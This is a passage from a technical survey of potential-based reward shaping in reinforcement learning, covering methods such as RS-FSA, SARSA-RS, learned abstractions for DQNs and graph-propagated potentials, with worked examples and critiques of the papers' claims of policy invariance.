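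The tie between the hand-made and the unrevised potential is expected, since they are nearly the same function. For a square 20 steps from the goal in a straight line, one gives 0.75 and the other 0.80, and neither accounts for walls. The further gain of full RS-FSA must come from the revisions, which are its only difference from the unrevised version. One maze can't show how large the gain would be elsewhere, but it should depend on how much the walls lengthen the route, because in an open room there would be little to revise except the slips.

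The method also needs knowledge that a designer may not have. Grześ and Kudenko mention the location of the goal and the expected effect of every action. In the 2009 version, they add that if the rewards are unknown, the agent needs an estimate above their true average, or the potential may not be admissible.

### Does the guarantee survive the revisions?

Grześ and Kudenko state that the theoretical properties of R-max "are entirely preserved". They concede that the revised potential may be temporarily inadmissible if the agent has tried an action only a few times and been unlucky, but they consider this very improbable because the expected outcome starts with a count in its favour.

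The free-space model can easily underestimate the success rate of a single action. If the true rate is 0.8, the estimate is too low after one try if that try was a slip, which happens 20% of the time. The probability of an underestimate is 36% after two tries, 49% after three, and 18% after four. The potential of a state is less likely to be too low, because it depends on a whole route and the model still assumes that untried actions on that route always succeed. In the test maze the error would also be small, since an underestimated move would add only a fraction of a step to the plan, and each extra step lowers the potential by at most 0.01. But the potential of a square near the goal depends on only one or two actions, so a few unlucky slips can push it below the true value.

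The top-up in step 4 is meant to repair this. It adds imagined successes to every action with a count below m until the count reaches m. Suppose the agent has tried an action twice and slipped both times. With the initial count, the model holds one success and two slips. The top-up adds two successes, which raises the estimated success rate to 3/5, still below the true 0.8. But Grześ and Kudenko claim admissibility only in comparison with the values R-max will compute, and 3/5 meets that standard because R-max could not estimate a higher rate after two slips in five tries. This remains true after later tries, because the imagined successes stay in the count and keep the free-space estimate at or above the best that R-max can still reach.

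So after the reset, the potential is optimistic relative to the model that R-max will learn. Whether it is also optimistic for the actual maze depends on how accurate that model is, and therefore on m. The theory requires an m large enough to make the estimates reliable. With m = 5, the observed success rate has a standard deviation of 0.18 around the true 0.8, so the test provides little evidence about the guarantee.

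Before the reset, the guarantee of Asmuth and colleagues doesn't apply, because its condition can fail. The agent may settle on a poor route and leave a better one untried. This phase lasts at most k episodes for each state-action pair, plus a final k, because each pair can become known only once and the reset comes after the first run of k idle episodes. If episodes have a maximum length, the number of bad steps remains polynomial, with an extra term that grows with k. An inadmissible potential also can't corrupt what the agent has learned, because it never enters the R-max model.

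The claim of full preservation is therefore too strong. A weaker guarantee looks provable in mazes and similar tasks, but Grześ and Kudenko argue only informally for the reset and don't prove a bound for the complete algorithm. They didn't test a version without the reset, so their results can't establish how often the potential became inadmissible or whether the top-up ever mattered. The unrevised version keeps the original guarantee in this maze because its potential is admissible from the start and never changes.

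### When the abstract model is wrong

Solving an abstract model assigns a value to every abstract state, not only to those on the best route, which limits the harm an error in the model can do. Grześ and Kudenko had earlier derived potentials from a symbolic plan, which describes only one way to the goal.

Suppose a start room has doors to an east room and a west room, and the model contains a door from each of these to the goal room. With γ = 0.9 for each door and a reward of 1 for entering the goal room, the east and west rooms are worth 1 and the start room 0.9. In reality, the door from the east room to the goal is blocked. An agent that discovers this has to return to the start room, for a shaping reward of 0.81 − 1 = −0.19. It can then enter the west room for a shaping reward of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. If the potential instead came from a plan through the east room and the west room had potential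 0, that last step would earn −0.9, so the shaping would discourage the agent from taking the route that works.

The agent can also revise the model. Once it deletes the door that doesn't exist and solves the model again, the east room is worth 0.81 and the way back earns exactly 0. Revision matters more when the model lacks a door that does exist. If the model then contains no route to the goal, every room is worth 0 and the potential gives no guidance until the agent discovers the door and adds it. Either correction changes the potential during ground learning, which affects stored values and rewards as any other revision would.

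*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* tests the effect of leaving errors in the abstract model uncorrected. The agent had to cross a map of eight rooms, with a potential computed from a model of the rooms and their connections. One faulty model included an impossible passage straight to the goal, and another included that passage and a second impossible one. Learning slowed as errors were added, but the agent still found the best policy in each case, and even the worst model was better than no model.

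### Abstractions stacked in layers

The same paper extends the idea to several layers. The designer supplies a series of models from the coarsest to the ground task, for example a map of rooms, a grid, and a robot with continuous position and speed. The agent learns the coarsest one first. Its value function then becomes the potential for learning the next, and so on down:

Φ(s) = V(φ(s))

where φ(s) is the abstract state that contains s in the layer above. Within each layer the potential stays fixed. Unlike Marthi's agent, this one doesn't estimate the abstract models from experience in the ground task. It trains in simulators that the designer has built, and the layers need not have the same actions.

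The method keeps non-zero potentials at the end of an episode, so the shaped task can have a different best policy from the original task. The agent therefore runs two learners on the same transitions. One receives the shaping rewards and chooses the actions, while the other receives only the task reward and supplies the final policy. The second learner converges to the optimum if it uses an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning and the first keeps trying every action. The potentials then affect only exploration, but the agent has to make twice as many updates.

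A theorem in the paper limits how bad a guide it can be. If the agent followed the best policy of the shaped task, its loss in task value would be at most

2n(ε + γν)/(1 − γ)²

Here n is the number of abstract states, and ν measures how much value varies among the ground states where the agent can enter a region, so it is zero if rooms connect only through single doorways. The number ε measures how much the shaped policy and an optimal one differ in their probabilities of leaving a region for each neighbour after a given number of steps. With eight abstract states and γ = 0.9, the bound is informative only if ε + γν is below 0.000625, because no policy can lose more than 1 in a task whose single reward is 1. Computing ε also requires knowing both policies. A designer can therefore hardly use the theorem to check an abstraction, although it explains what makes one good.

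In a map of four rooms, all agents learned the route fairly easily. In the eight-room map, plain Q-learning didn't learn it in reasonable time, but the shaped agent did. It also learned faster than Delayed Q-learning, an algorithm that also has a polynomial guarantee. The comparison fairly counted the steps the shaped agent had spent learning the abstraction, which such tests easily neglect.

### When an abstraction yields a useful potential

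Canonaco and colleagues also take the abstraction from the designer, solve it before training and keep the potential fixed, so the potential doesn't depend on the agent's experience. They find that for the potential to help value iteration that starts from zero, its largest error must be no larger than the largest optimal value. Each sweep multiplies the error bound by γ, so with γ = 0.9, a potential whose largest error is a tenth of the largest optimal value saves about 22 sweeps. This result is about computation. For learning from experience, they rely on Wiewiora's equivalence. For policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, they show that the potential acts as a baseline, an amount subtracted from the return to make the updates less noisy.

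They also dispute the need for two learners when the only reward is for reaching a goal. Shaping preserves the ranking of policies that reach the goal within the time limit, because all their episodes end with the same potential. A policy that runs out of time beside the goal keeps some shaping reward even though it never reached the goal. If the abstraction gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, its values never exceed 1, so this extra reward is at most γᴴ after H steps, and a policy that always arrives in time still does better. In the eight-room map, a single shaped Q-learner outperformed the pair of learners.

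In tasks with other rewards, the time limit must be long enough for discounting to shrink the leftover term. By their formula, an episode must last at least 918 steps if γ = 0.99, rewards and potentials are at most 1, and the difference between the best policy and the next best is 0.01.

Their harder tests used three Atari games and small neural networks that read the console's memory, over 10 runs each.

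| Game | What the abstraction leaves out | Abstract states | Result with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | The cars | 177 | Faster learning, but a lower final score than a network trained on images |
| Q*bert | The enemies | 1,172,830 | Matched the image network with about a quarter of the interactions |
| Venture | The enemies, and everything inside the treasure rooms | 106,929 | Best score by a wide margin |

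The image network is a weak comparison because it had to learn from pixels what the abstraction read directly from labelled memory cells. The gain over the same small network without shaping was smallest in Freeway. Canonaco and colleagues suggest this is because the abstract model leaves out the cars the agent has to dodge, and because the agent finds rewards easily there even without shaping. In Venture, by contrast, the agent has to carry out a long plan before it earns any reward.

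The abstraction for Venture omits the treasure rooms because the monsters there are so aggressive that the best path to the treasure depends mostly on where they are. A potential that ignored the monsters would send the agent the wrong way. Whether an abstraction will help depends on whether the omitted details change which way the agent should go, much more than on the number of states. A designer who knows the game can judge that in advance, but an agent that has to build its own abstraction can't, unless it has already learned enough about the task to tell which details matter.

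## Potentials from a coarse value function learned in parallel

An agent that builds an abstract model gets no help from shaping until it has explored enough to solve that model. In SARSA-RS, which Grześ and Kudenko presented in 2008 and extended in 2010, the designer lays a second, coarser grid over the states, and the agent learns a value for each cell of that grid while it learns the task. Those values are the potential, so shaping can start as soon as the agent finds its first reward. SARSA-RS builds no model, so unlike Marthi's method it needs no larger actions or transition probabilities.

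### SARSA-RS step by step

Every ground state s lies in one cell z. The agent keeps a table Q(s,a) for the ground states, a table V(z) for the cells, and a counter t that tracks the steps since the last update to V. Both tables and the counter start at zero. After each move from s to s' with reward r, the agent does the following.

1. It looks up the cell z' that contains s' and adds 1 to t.
2. It passes r through a filter that the designer has written, which gives the coarse reward rᵥ.
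3. If it has entered a new cell, or if rᵥ isn't zero, it updates the value of the cell it was in and resets t to zero: V(z) ← V(z) + αᵥ[rᵥ + γᵗV(z') − V(z)]
4. It computes the shaping reward F = γV(z') − V(z).
5. It picks the next action by the ε-greedy rule and updates Q(s,a) by SARSA, with r + F as the reward.

The counter is needed because the agent can spend many steps in one cell, and the value of the next cell must be discounted for all of them. Grześ and Kudenko included the filter because they worried that shaping rewards could obscure the task reward and lead to poor solutions.

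If γ = 0.99 and two neighbouring cells have values 0.8 and 0.9, a step within the first cell gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.008, whatever its direction. A step from the first cell into the second gives 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.091. So the shaping reward again guides the agent only at the borders between cells.

Those figures assume that V doesn't change. Suppose the agent takes four steps inside the first cell and crosses on the fifth, with αᵥ = 0.1. The target for the cell it leaves is 0.99⁵ × 0.9 = 0.856, so the cell's value rises from 0.8 to 0.8056. Because the algorithm updates V (step 3) before it computes the shaping reward (step 4), the crossing then earns 0.0854 instead of 0.091. The 0.0056 difference is the leftover from same-version pairing, here with the newer values in both terms.

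*Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (2021) cites Devlin and Kudenko's theorem to explain why SARSA-RS doesn't change the final policy, but the theorem requires chronological pairing. To meet that condition, the agent would have to swap steps 3 and 4, remember the value it used on arriving in each state, and subtract that same number on leaving.

The pseudocode also has no special case for the end of an episode. If the goal shares a cell with the states around it, the update adds γᵗ times the cell's own value to the final reward. If that reward is 1 and the agent spends 20 steps in the cell each time, V(z) rises towards 1/(1 − 0.99²⁰), or about 5.5, although the return from the point of entry is only 0.83. Giving the goal its own cell, with a value fixed at zero, prevents this.

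### Why a coarse table learns sooner

In a corridor of 100 squares with a reward of 1 at the far exit, one-step updates with a learning rate of 1 carry the reward back only three squares in the ground table after three direct walks. Suppose the squares are also grouped into ten cells of ten. The first walk sets the value of the last cell to 1. The second sets the value of the cell before it to 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904, because the agent spends ten steps there before entering the last cell. The third gives the cell before that a value of 0.818. After three walks, 30 squares have a useful potential, and after ten walks the whole corridor does.

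Smaller learning rates slow both tables down, but the coarse one still learns faster. It also has fewer values, because it stores one per cell, while the ground table stores one for each action in every state. The agent can learn about a cell from any visit to it, even if it never returns to the same square. The extra computation is small, with at most one update of V for each update of Q.

### The Mountain Car tests

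Grześ and Kudenko tested SARSA-RS on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car in a valley must swing back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. They divided the state, which consists of the car's position and speed, into grids of three sizes, ran each agent 10 times and compared the total reward collected during training. Both learning rates were 0.1, and ε fell from 0.3 to 0.01 over the run.

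| Ground grid | Ground states per cell | Episodes | Total reward, SARSA | Total reward, SARSA-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 × 21 | 4 | 10,000 | 1500 | 2500 |
| 40 × 40 | 8 | 20,000 | 1500 | 4500 |
| 100 × 100 | 20 | about 47,000 | 1500 | about 7200 |

The differences were statistically significant, and the ratio grew from 1.7 to 4.8 as the grid became finer. Grześ and Kudenko conclude that the method helps more on bigger problems, but all three rows describe the same car in the same valley, and only the size of the agent's table changed. The shaped agent on the finest grid averaged a reward of 0.15 per episode, the same as plain SARSA on the coarsest. The training periods differ in length, so the match is only rough, but it suggests that shaping mostly made up for the reward lost to a needlessly fine table. A fine grid can still be worthwhile if it allows a better final policy, which total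 reward over training doesn't measure.

Mountain Car usually gives a reward of −1 per step until the car reaches the top of the right-hand hill. In this test, the car received 1 for reaching the right-hand hill, −1 for reaching the left-hand one and 0 otherwise, and the filter replaced negative rewards with zero. With the usual reward, the same filter would have set every reward to zero, and the potential would have stayed at zero.

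### The version with tile coding

In a single grid, updating the value of one state does not change the value of a neighbouring state across a cell border. Tile coding reduces this separation by laying several slightly displaced grids over the state space. A state falls into one tile of each grid, and its value is the sum of those tiles' weights, so an update for one state also changes the values of neighbours that share any of its tiles. In *Learning Potential for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning with Tile Coding*, Grześ and Kudenko used small tiles for Q and larger ones for V.

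They also changed three details. The filter divides every reward by 10, so that the potential has less influence than the task reward. The agent stores the value it computes when it enters a state and subtracts it when it leaves (chronological pairing). The last move of an episode gets no shaping reward. Grześ later found that this can still favour the wrong exit, but it should do little harm in Mountain Car, since states near the good exit have the higher potential.

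The baseline was stronger this time because it used eligibility traces, which pass each reward back over many recent moves at once (up to 56 here). Traces address the same problem as a coarse potential, so they leave less for shaping to improve. Grześ and Kudenko ran every test 30 times.

- In Mountain Car, shaping helped with and without traces, and results varied less between runs.
- In Car Parking, where a car has to drive into a space, shaping made results more stable but didn't improve them. When Grześ and Kudenko doubled the size of the area, it did.
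- In Boat, where the agent steers across a river with a strong current, shaping helped with 5 possible headings, more with 20 and most with 40.

The Boat test comes closest to isolating a cause. Adding headings enlarges the Q-function but not V, so the coarse learner's lead should grow, and it did. With 40 headings, the shaped agent at first learned about as fast as an unshaped agent with 5, and it ended up with better results. The performance of shaped and unshaped agents drew closer late in training, and Grześ and Kudenko suggest switching the shaping off at some point. They also expect the method to work best when a few of the state variables are enough to guide the agent to the goal and it is rewarded only there.

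### A wall inside a cell

Grześ and Kudenko call the design of the coarse level "a mixture of art and engineering". The agent learns a misleading potential if the coarse level leaves out a feature that matters, and irrelevant features make the potential slower to learn. In Mountain Car, grouping states by position alone would give the same potential to a car rolling uphill at full speed and a car stalled at the same position.

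Walls cause the same problem in a maze. Suppose a hall has two openings, one to a dead-end alcove and one to a passage that leads to a treasury with an exit worth 1. Only a wall separates the alcove from the treasury, and the coarse grid puts both in one cell. Every move takes one step and γ = 0.9. The true values are 1 for the treasury, 0.9 for the passage, 0.81 for the hall and 0.729 for the alcove. Suppose the coarse values learned so far are 0.9 for the shared cell, 0.8 for the passage and 0.7 for the hall.

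A step from the hall into the alcove now earns a shaping reward of 0.81 − 0.7 = 0.11, while a step into the passage earns 0.72 − 0.7 = 0.02, so the shaping favors the dead end. Stepping back out of the alcove earns 0.63 − 0.9 = −0.27, so the agent can't gain shaping reward by going in and out.

The ground table can correct the mistake. Suppose the potential is fixed, Q starts at zero with a learning rate of 1, and the agent tries the alcove first. Entering it then has an implied value of 0.81, against 0.7 for the untried passage. On the way back, the agent learns that leaving the alcove is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. It goes in once more, which lowers the value of entering to 0.656, and then takes the passage. With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent that never explores at random makes 13 trips into the alcove before it tries the passage. An unshaped agent that started the same way and then chose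 at random would make two on average. The bad grouping slows the agent down, but it still ends up on the right route.

In SARSA-RS the coarse value would also change. The first return from the alcove lowers the shared cell's value from 0.9 to 0.873, and every exit through the treasury raises it again, so the size of the error depends on where the agent has been. More experience can't remove the error, because the cell has a single value, which can't equal both 0.729 and 1.

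In his doctoral thesis, *Automating Abstraction For Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Burden (2020) looked for this effect in six mazes where the agent had to collect flags and carry them to a goal. He divided each maze into square cells without regard to the walls, usually with sides of 3 to 10 maze squares, and solved an abstract MDP over these cells to get the potential. For comparison, he drew a second set of cells by hand to match the rooms. Over 10 runs per maze, agents with square cells often learned as fast as those with hand-drawn cells, and sometimes faster, although many of the square cells straddled walls. All the shaped agents did better than the unshaped one.

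Burden attributes this partly to smaller cells having more borders, since the agent gets directions only when it crosses one. In the standard maze, cells of 5 × 5 squares did about as well as the hand-drawn rooms and took a similar time to solve, whereas the smallest cells took far longer. Burden concedes that the comparison with the unshaped agent is less fair, because the abstract MDP contained the positions of the flags and the open connections between cells. In the largest maze, the shaped agents also settled on a policy that never collected the last flag.

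### From tables to deep Q-networks

A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the Q-table with a neural network. Burden and Kudenko (2020) argue in *Uniform State Abstraction For Reinforcement Learning* that this removes the advantage SARSA-RS depends on. Each update to the network changes its estimates for many states at once. The coarse table still changes one entry per update, and the agent has to visit each cell several times before its value is accurate, so the table falls behind the network it is supposed to guide. Until it catches up, its shaping rewards can mislead the agent.

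To fix this, they drop parallel learning and return to Marthi's order, in which the agent learns the model first and shapes the reward afterwards. The method has four stages.

1. The designer divides each state variable into equal intervals, which gives the cells, and marks one or more cells as goals.
2. The agent explores without training its network. It mostly picks the action it has tried least in its current region, where regions are larger than cells so that it travels further. It records every move from one cell to another.
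3. It builds an abstract MDP in which each recorded move is an action that always succeeds and costs 1, and solves it by value iteration with the goals at zero.
4. It trains the DQN with the resulting values as a fixed potential.

The method saves time because a cell needs only one visit to enter the model. The values then measure how many cell borders the agent must cross to reach the goal. Burden and Kudenko had also tried using the average task reward collected between cells. That worked in Mountain Car but did poorly in Puddle World, where the agent crosses a square containing puddles that carry an extra penalty. Poor early moves through a cell lowered the estimate for the whole cell.

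The agent treats its recorded moves as certain because it receives shaping rewards only for moves it has already made. This is reasonable for computing F, but it can make the potential inaccurate. If the agent once got through a gap by a rare accident, the model includes the gap as a reliable shortcut, and the cells in front of it get values that are too high.

Burden and Kudenko describe a shaping reward that the agent receives only when it changes cells. This omits the (γ − 1)Φ term for each step within a cell. With γ = 0.99, a cell ten crossings from the goal has a potential of −9.6, so the omitted term is about 0.1 per step. At 70 crossings it is 0.5, half the size of the usual penalty of −1 per step. If their code follows this description, the shaping rewards don't telescope, so the policy invariance that Burden claims for the method isn't guaranteed. Including the term for every step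 within a cell would restore the guarantee.

They compared the method with a plain DQN and with a DQN that used the coarse table of SARSA-RS.

| Task | Cells | Exploration episodes | Training episodes | Effect of SARSA-RS table on DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2,500 | 500 | 500 | Somewhat slower learning |
| Puddle World | 2,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Slightly faster learning |
| Catcher | 40,000 | 500 | 1,000 | Slightly faster learning |

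In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling squares. The new method beat both alternatives by a clear margin in all three tasks. Burden and Kudenko published the scores as curves with 95% confidence bands and gave no final numbers.

Those curves show reward against elapsed time, including the exploration phase. Exploration doubles the number of episodes in two of the tasks but adds little time, because the agent doesn't train its network during it. Elapsed time is a fair measure for a simulator on a desktop computer, but the method would look less favourable on a robot, where every episode takes real time. The new method was also given the cells that contained the goal, while the coarse table in SARSA-RS had to learn this from rewards. The experiment supports the claim that a coarse table learns too slowly for a DQN, but part of the margin may come from that extra information.

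### Groupings that a network learns

Equal intervals also become unmanageable when a state has many variables. Dividing each of d variables into n intervals gives nᵈ cells, so ten intervals give 10,000 cells for four variables and ten billion for ten. For a camera image, where every pixel is a variable, even two intervals per pixel give far too many cells. *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* makes the same objection to SARSA-RS and describes writing down a grouping in advance for such inputs as almost impossible.

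Burden therefore had the agent learn its abstraction, using a method he calls Latent Property State Abstraction. The method uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the image from them. A good reconstruction requires the numbers to capture whatever determines most of the picture, such as the position of a car. These numbers replace the cell. Because they vary continuously, there are no cell borders, and the potential can change with every step.

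He tested the method on Car Racing, in which the agent sees a track from above and earns reward for each new segment it reaches. The images came from a car driving at random, and the autoencoder compressed each one to 128 numbers. A DQN then trained for 8,000 episodes, seeing only those numbers for four frames at a time. Its largest action value in each state, multiplied by 0.0025, became the fixed potential for a second DQN that learned from the full images.

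Over 25 runs of about 24 hours each, the shaped DQN learned faster than an unshaped one and stayed ahead until both reached similar, near-optimal scores. The DQN that saw only the compressed images improved quickly and then got stuck at a lower level. Although it was too limited to master the task, its values were good enough to guide the shaped DQN, which therefore didn't simply copy a finished solution.

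The curves leave out the work of preparing the potential. The first DQN drove as many episodes as the second, and the autoencoder had to be trained before that. The shaped agent also ran more slowly, at 13.4 steps per second compared with 18.5 without shaping. Burden acknowledges that in Car Racing the preparation takes more work than the shaping saves, and presents the method as a proof of concept.

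A learned abstraction can also group states badly. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce pixels, so it may drop a detail that takes up few pixels but matters to the agent. In Car Racing, a small change in the display of the steering angle can mean that the car is about to leave the track. If that change is lost, the two situations get nearly the same potential, much like the alcove and the treasury. Images from random driving may also differ from what a skilled driver sees, and the autoencoder compresses unfamiliar images less reliably.

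To make training more efficient, Burden proposes training the two DQNs in alternation, or letting the one that takes compressed images as input learn from the other's experience. Either would bring back the parallel learning of SARSA-RS, with a network in place of the coarse table, but he tested neither.

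## Potentials fitted to observed returns and trajectories

After an episode ends, an agent can calculate how much reward followed each state it visited. It can then fit a function to these returns and use that function as the potential, without an abstract model or a coarser grid.

### Full and bootstrapped returns

Suppose an agent walks through four states, A, B, C and D, and in D opens one of five doors at random. One door gives a reward of 1, the others give nothing, and every door ends the episode. In a regression on full returns, the target for each state is the discounted reward that followed it. In a regression on bootstrapped returns, the target is r + γΦ(s'), where the current potential of the next state, Φ(s'), replaces the later rewards. The table shows both targets for γ = 0.9. The "later potentials" are 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 for A to D.

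| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True average return | 0.146 | 0.162 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| Full return, right door | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Full return, wrong door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the full return | 0.292 | 0.324 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| Bootstrapped target, right door, potentials at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bootstrapped target, right door, later potentials | 0.09 | 0.135 | 0.18 | 1 |
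| Standard deviation of the bootstrapped target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

After the first success, full returns give all four states a potential. Bootstrapped targets change only D's potential, and the agent needs at least three more passes before A's changes. Full returns have an advantage here because a learned potential helps only if it becomes informative before the agent's own values do.

The drawback of full returns is that they are noisy. At A, their standard deviation is twice their average, and reducing the standard error to 0.029 takes 100 episodes. The bootstrapped target for A doesn't vary, because A always leads to B, but it is only as accurate as B's potential. Here the target is 0.09, well below the true value of 0.146.

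The two also respond differently when the policy improves. Suppose the agent has stored 80 episodes with random doors, 16 of them successful, then learns which door to open and adds 20 successes. A is now worth 0.729, but the average full return from A over all 100 episodes is 0.262. Most of those returns come from a policy the agent no longer follows, and the agent has to discard the old episodes to remove them. With bootstrapping, it can keep most of the old data and discard only the old steps out of D. An old step from A to B is still correct about where A leads, even if the episode ended at a wrong door, and its target becomes the correct 0.729 once B's potential reaches 0.81.

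A potential fitted to a single success also biases the agent towards the route it happened to find. Each step along that route gives a shaping reward of 0, while stepping from A to a state with potential 0 gives −0.729. The agent may therefore be slow to discover a shortcut through states it has never visited.

### Stages between subgoals

An agent can also use observed rewards for part of an episode and bootstrap the rest, as in Takato Okudo and Seiji Yamada's *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation*. A person names a few subgoals in order, such as two doorways on the way to the goal, and the agent splits each episode when it reaches each one. This gives n + 1 stages for n subgoals, and the stages serve as the abstract states. The method only needs a way to recognise a subgoal, whereas SARSA-RS needs a cell for every state.

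When a stage ends, the agent updates that stage's value with the SARSA-RS rule, but uses all the discounted reward collected during the stage instead of the filtered reward from the last step. The goal has to count as the last subgoal; otherwise, a reward given only at the goal would never reach the stage values. The shaping reward encourages the agent when it reaches a subgoal and is slightly negative on every other step. According to the text, new values apply only from the next episode, which would avoid revisions during an episode, but in the pseudocode they apply immediately.

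Ten people without expertise in the tasks each chose two subgoals for a map of four rooms and two for pinball, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles. The table shows how many episodes the agents needed on average before they could finish within a set number of steps. The fixed bonus is a potential of the same size as the goal reward at each subgoal and 0 elsewhere.

| Task | Chosen subgoals | Random subgoals | No shaping | Fixed bonus |
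|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, 50 steps | 33.0 | 36.3 | 51.8 | 59.6 |
| Pinball, 500 steps | 115.3 | 147.3 | 163 | 157 |

The fixed bonus did little because the agent loses it on the next step. Random subgoals did nearly as well as chosen ones in the four rooms, where about 65% of the random subgoals lay on an optimal route, compared with only about 20% in pinball. The method didn't speed up the earliest episodes because all stage values start at zero.

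Okudo and Yamada also compared their subgoal method with SARSA-RS, giving each three abstract states. SARSA-RS did better in both navigation tasks but worse in a task where a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object. The designer had no natural way to divide that task's 25 state variables into three cells. The subgoal method reached a success rate of 0.67 on this task, compared with 0.63 without shaping, but this is an average of only five runs.

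They cite Devlin and Kudenko for policy invariance, but a stage depends on where the agent has been, and in the four rooms the agent's table recorded only its current square. Suppose two routes meet in one square, only one of them passes a subgoal, and the stages before and after the subgoal have potentials of 0.5 and 0.8. The agent collects about 0.3 more shaping reward on the route with the subgoal. It collects correspondingly less later, but a table that doesn't distinguish the stages averages this reduction over both routes. With one-step updates, the agent therefore still favours the route with the subgoal by about 0.3, even if the other route is slightly shorter. Adding the stage to the state would fix this. No harm showed up in the four rooms, where final performance didn't differ significantly between the methods.

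### Spreading reward over a graph

*Reward Propagation Using Graph Convolutional Networks* (Klissarov and Precup, 2020) derives a potential from the agent's trajectories alone, without subgoals from a person who knows the task. The method treats each state as a node in a graph and each possible transition as an edge. The full graph is usually too large to store, so each round of training uses only the states and transitions from recently sampled trajectories.

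A graph convolutional network, a neural network that computes each node's output from its own features and its neighbours', assigns every state a potential between 0 and 1. Its training loss has two parts. The first ties certain states to a target: the first and last state of each trajectory, and any state with a non-zero reward. The target is the reward passed through a sigmoid function, which turns a reward of 0 into 0.5 and a reward of 1 into 0.731. The second part spreads these values by penalising differences between neighbours:

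w × Σ [Φ(u) − Φ(v)]², summed over neighbouring states u and v

On the route from A to the right door, a network that matched both end targets exactly and minimised the differences in between would produce potentials of 0.5, 0.558, 0.616, 0.673 and 0.731, which rise evenly towards the reward with no discounting. A small w gives a simple slope from start to goal, while a larger w makes the potential follow the walls of a maze. Klissarov and Precup compare this trade-off between bias and variance to the one between bootstrapped and full returns.

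The penalty treats a step and its reverse alike. If the goal is on a ledge, the spot just below it gets a high potential because the agent can fall there from the ledge, even if it can't climb back up. Klissarov and Precup's network approximates how likely a state is to lie on a high-return path, rather than the value function. The exact calculation counts rewards before the state as well as after it, and takes too much computation for large problems.

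They train the policy on a weighted average of the unshaped and shaped values, mQ + (1 − m)QΦ. Since QΦ = Q − Φ, this equals Q − (1 − m)Φ, which is ordinary shaping with the potential scaled by 1 − m. With m = 0.9, their setting for Atari games, a tenth of the potential remains. In a navigation test, they found consistent improvements for m above 0.5, so a weak potential was enough to help.

A small example shows when such a potential can help. Going left from the start gives a reward of 0.1 after 2 steps, and going right gives a reward of 10 after 400 steps. The agent updates both actions in every iteration, so it doesn't need to explore. It learns from λ-returns, which range from the bootstrapped target at λ = 0 to the full return at λ = 1. The number of iterations before the agent preferred going right changed linearly with λ without shaping, but stayed roughly constant with it. The two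 counts were equal only at λ = 1, where the full return already carries the distant reward back in one update, so shaping doesn't speed up learning. However, Klissarov and Precup consider values of λ that high too noisy for practical use.

In larger tests, they used PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm.

- In three-dimensional mazes seen through a camera, shaping almost doubled PPO's score. A potential based on straight-line distance to the goal didn't help.
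- Shaping improved PPO in most of 20 Atari games, at a cost of about 6% in speed.
- It also helped in most of the simulated robots they tested, which received their reward only every 20 steps.

The method can't direct the agent to a reward it has never found. A bonus for unfamiliar states greatly improved scores in Venture, where rewards are hard to find, but lowered them in many other games.

Klissarov and Precup rely on the 1999 theorem for policy invariance. That theorem assumes a fixed potential, but their potential changes throughout training. PPO trains on fresh data, so old shaping rewards don't accumulate in a replay buffer. However, the graph network takes its input from the last hidden layer of the agent's network, so every policy update can shift the potential even when the graph network stays the same.

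### Learned rewards that are not potentials

Other methods learn from the same kind of experience but do not use potentials. In *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021), the agent ranks its stored trajectories by task return and trains a network to assign a reward to every state-action pair, so that trajectories with higher task returns also have higher total learned rewards. The agent learns its policy from these learned rewards alone and uses the task reward only for ranking. Bahrpeyma's survey distinguishes this kind of reward replacement from shaping.

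The learned reward isn't a difference of potentials, so its terms don't cancel along a trajectory. Memarian and colleagues instead prove that in an environment without randomness, two reward functions that rank all possible trajectories in the same order have the same optimal policies. This can fail when outcomes are random, because average reward depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order. Suppose a safe action always gives 0.5, and a gamble gives 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The safe action is better, since the gamble averages 0.4. If the learned rewards for these outcomes are 0.1, 1 and 0, the order is unchanged, but the gamble is now better because it still averages 0.4 and the safe action gives only 0.1.

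The agent also ranks only the trajectories it has stored, and Memarian and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't strictly meet the theorem's conditions. Still, in all six simulated robot tasks, with five runs each, the method learned faster than the same algorithm with the delayed task reward. In five of the tasks, it did about as well as the algorithm did with a dense, hand-designed reward.

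They considered using the learned reward as a potential but rejected the idea, because shaping is equivalent to setting the agent's initial values, and the agent can "learn away" its effect. That equivalence holds only for a fixed potential, so the objection is weaker when the agent keeps updating the potential.

*Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Vo and colleagues, 2024) adds a bonus to the task reward based on how often a state has appeared in successful trajectories. If a state has appeared in S successful and F failed trajectories, the agent draws a success rate at random from a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1. The bonus is this rate, rescaled and multiplied by a weight. For a state with no record, the draw is uniform between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. After one success and nine failures, the average drops to 0.167,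 so unfamiliar states look better and the agent explores them. In continuous spaces, the agent estimates the two counts from similar states it has stored.

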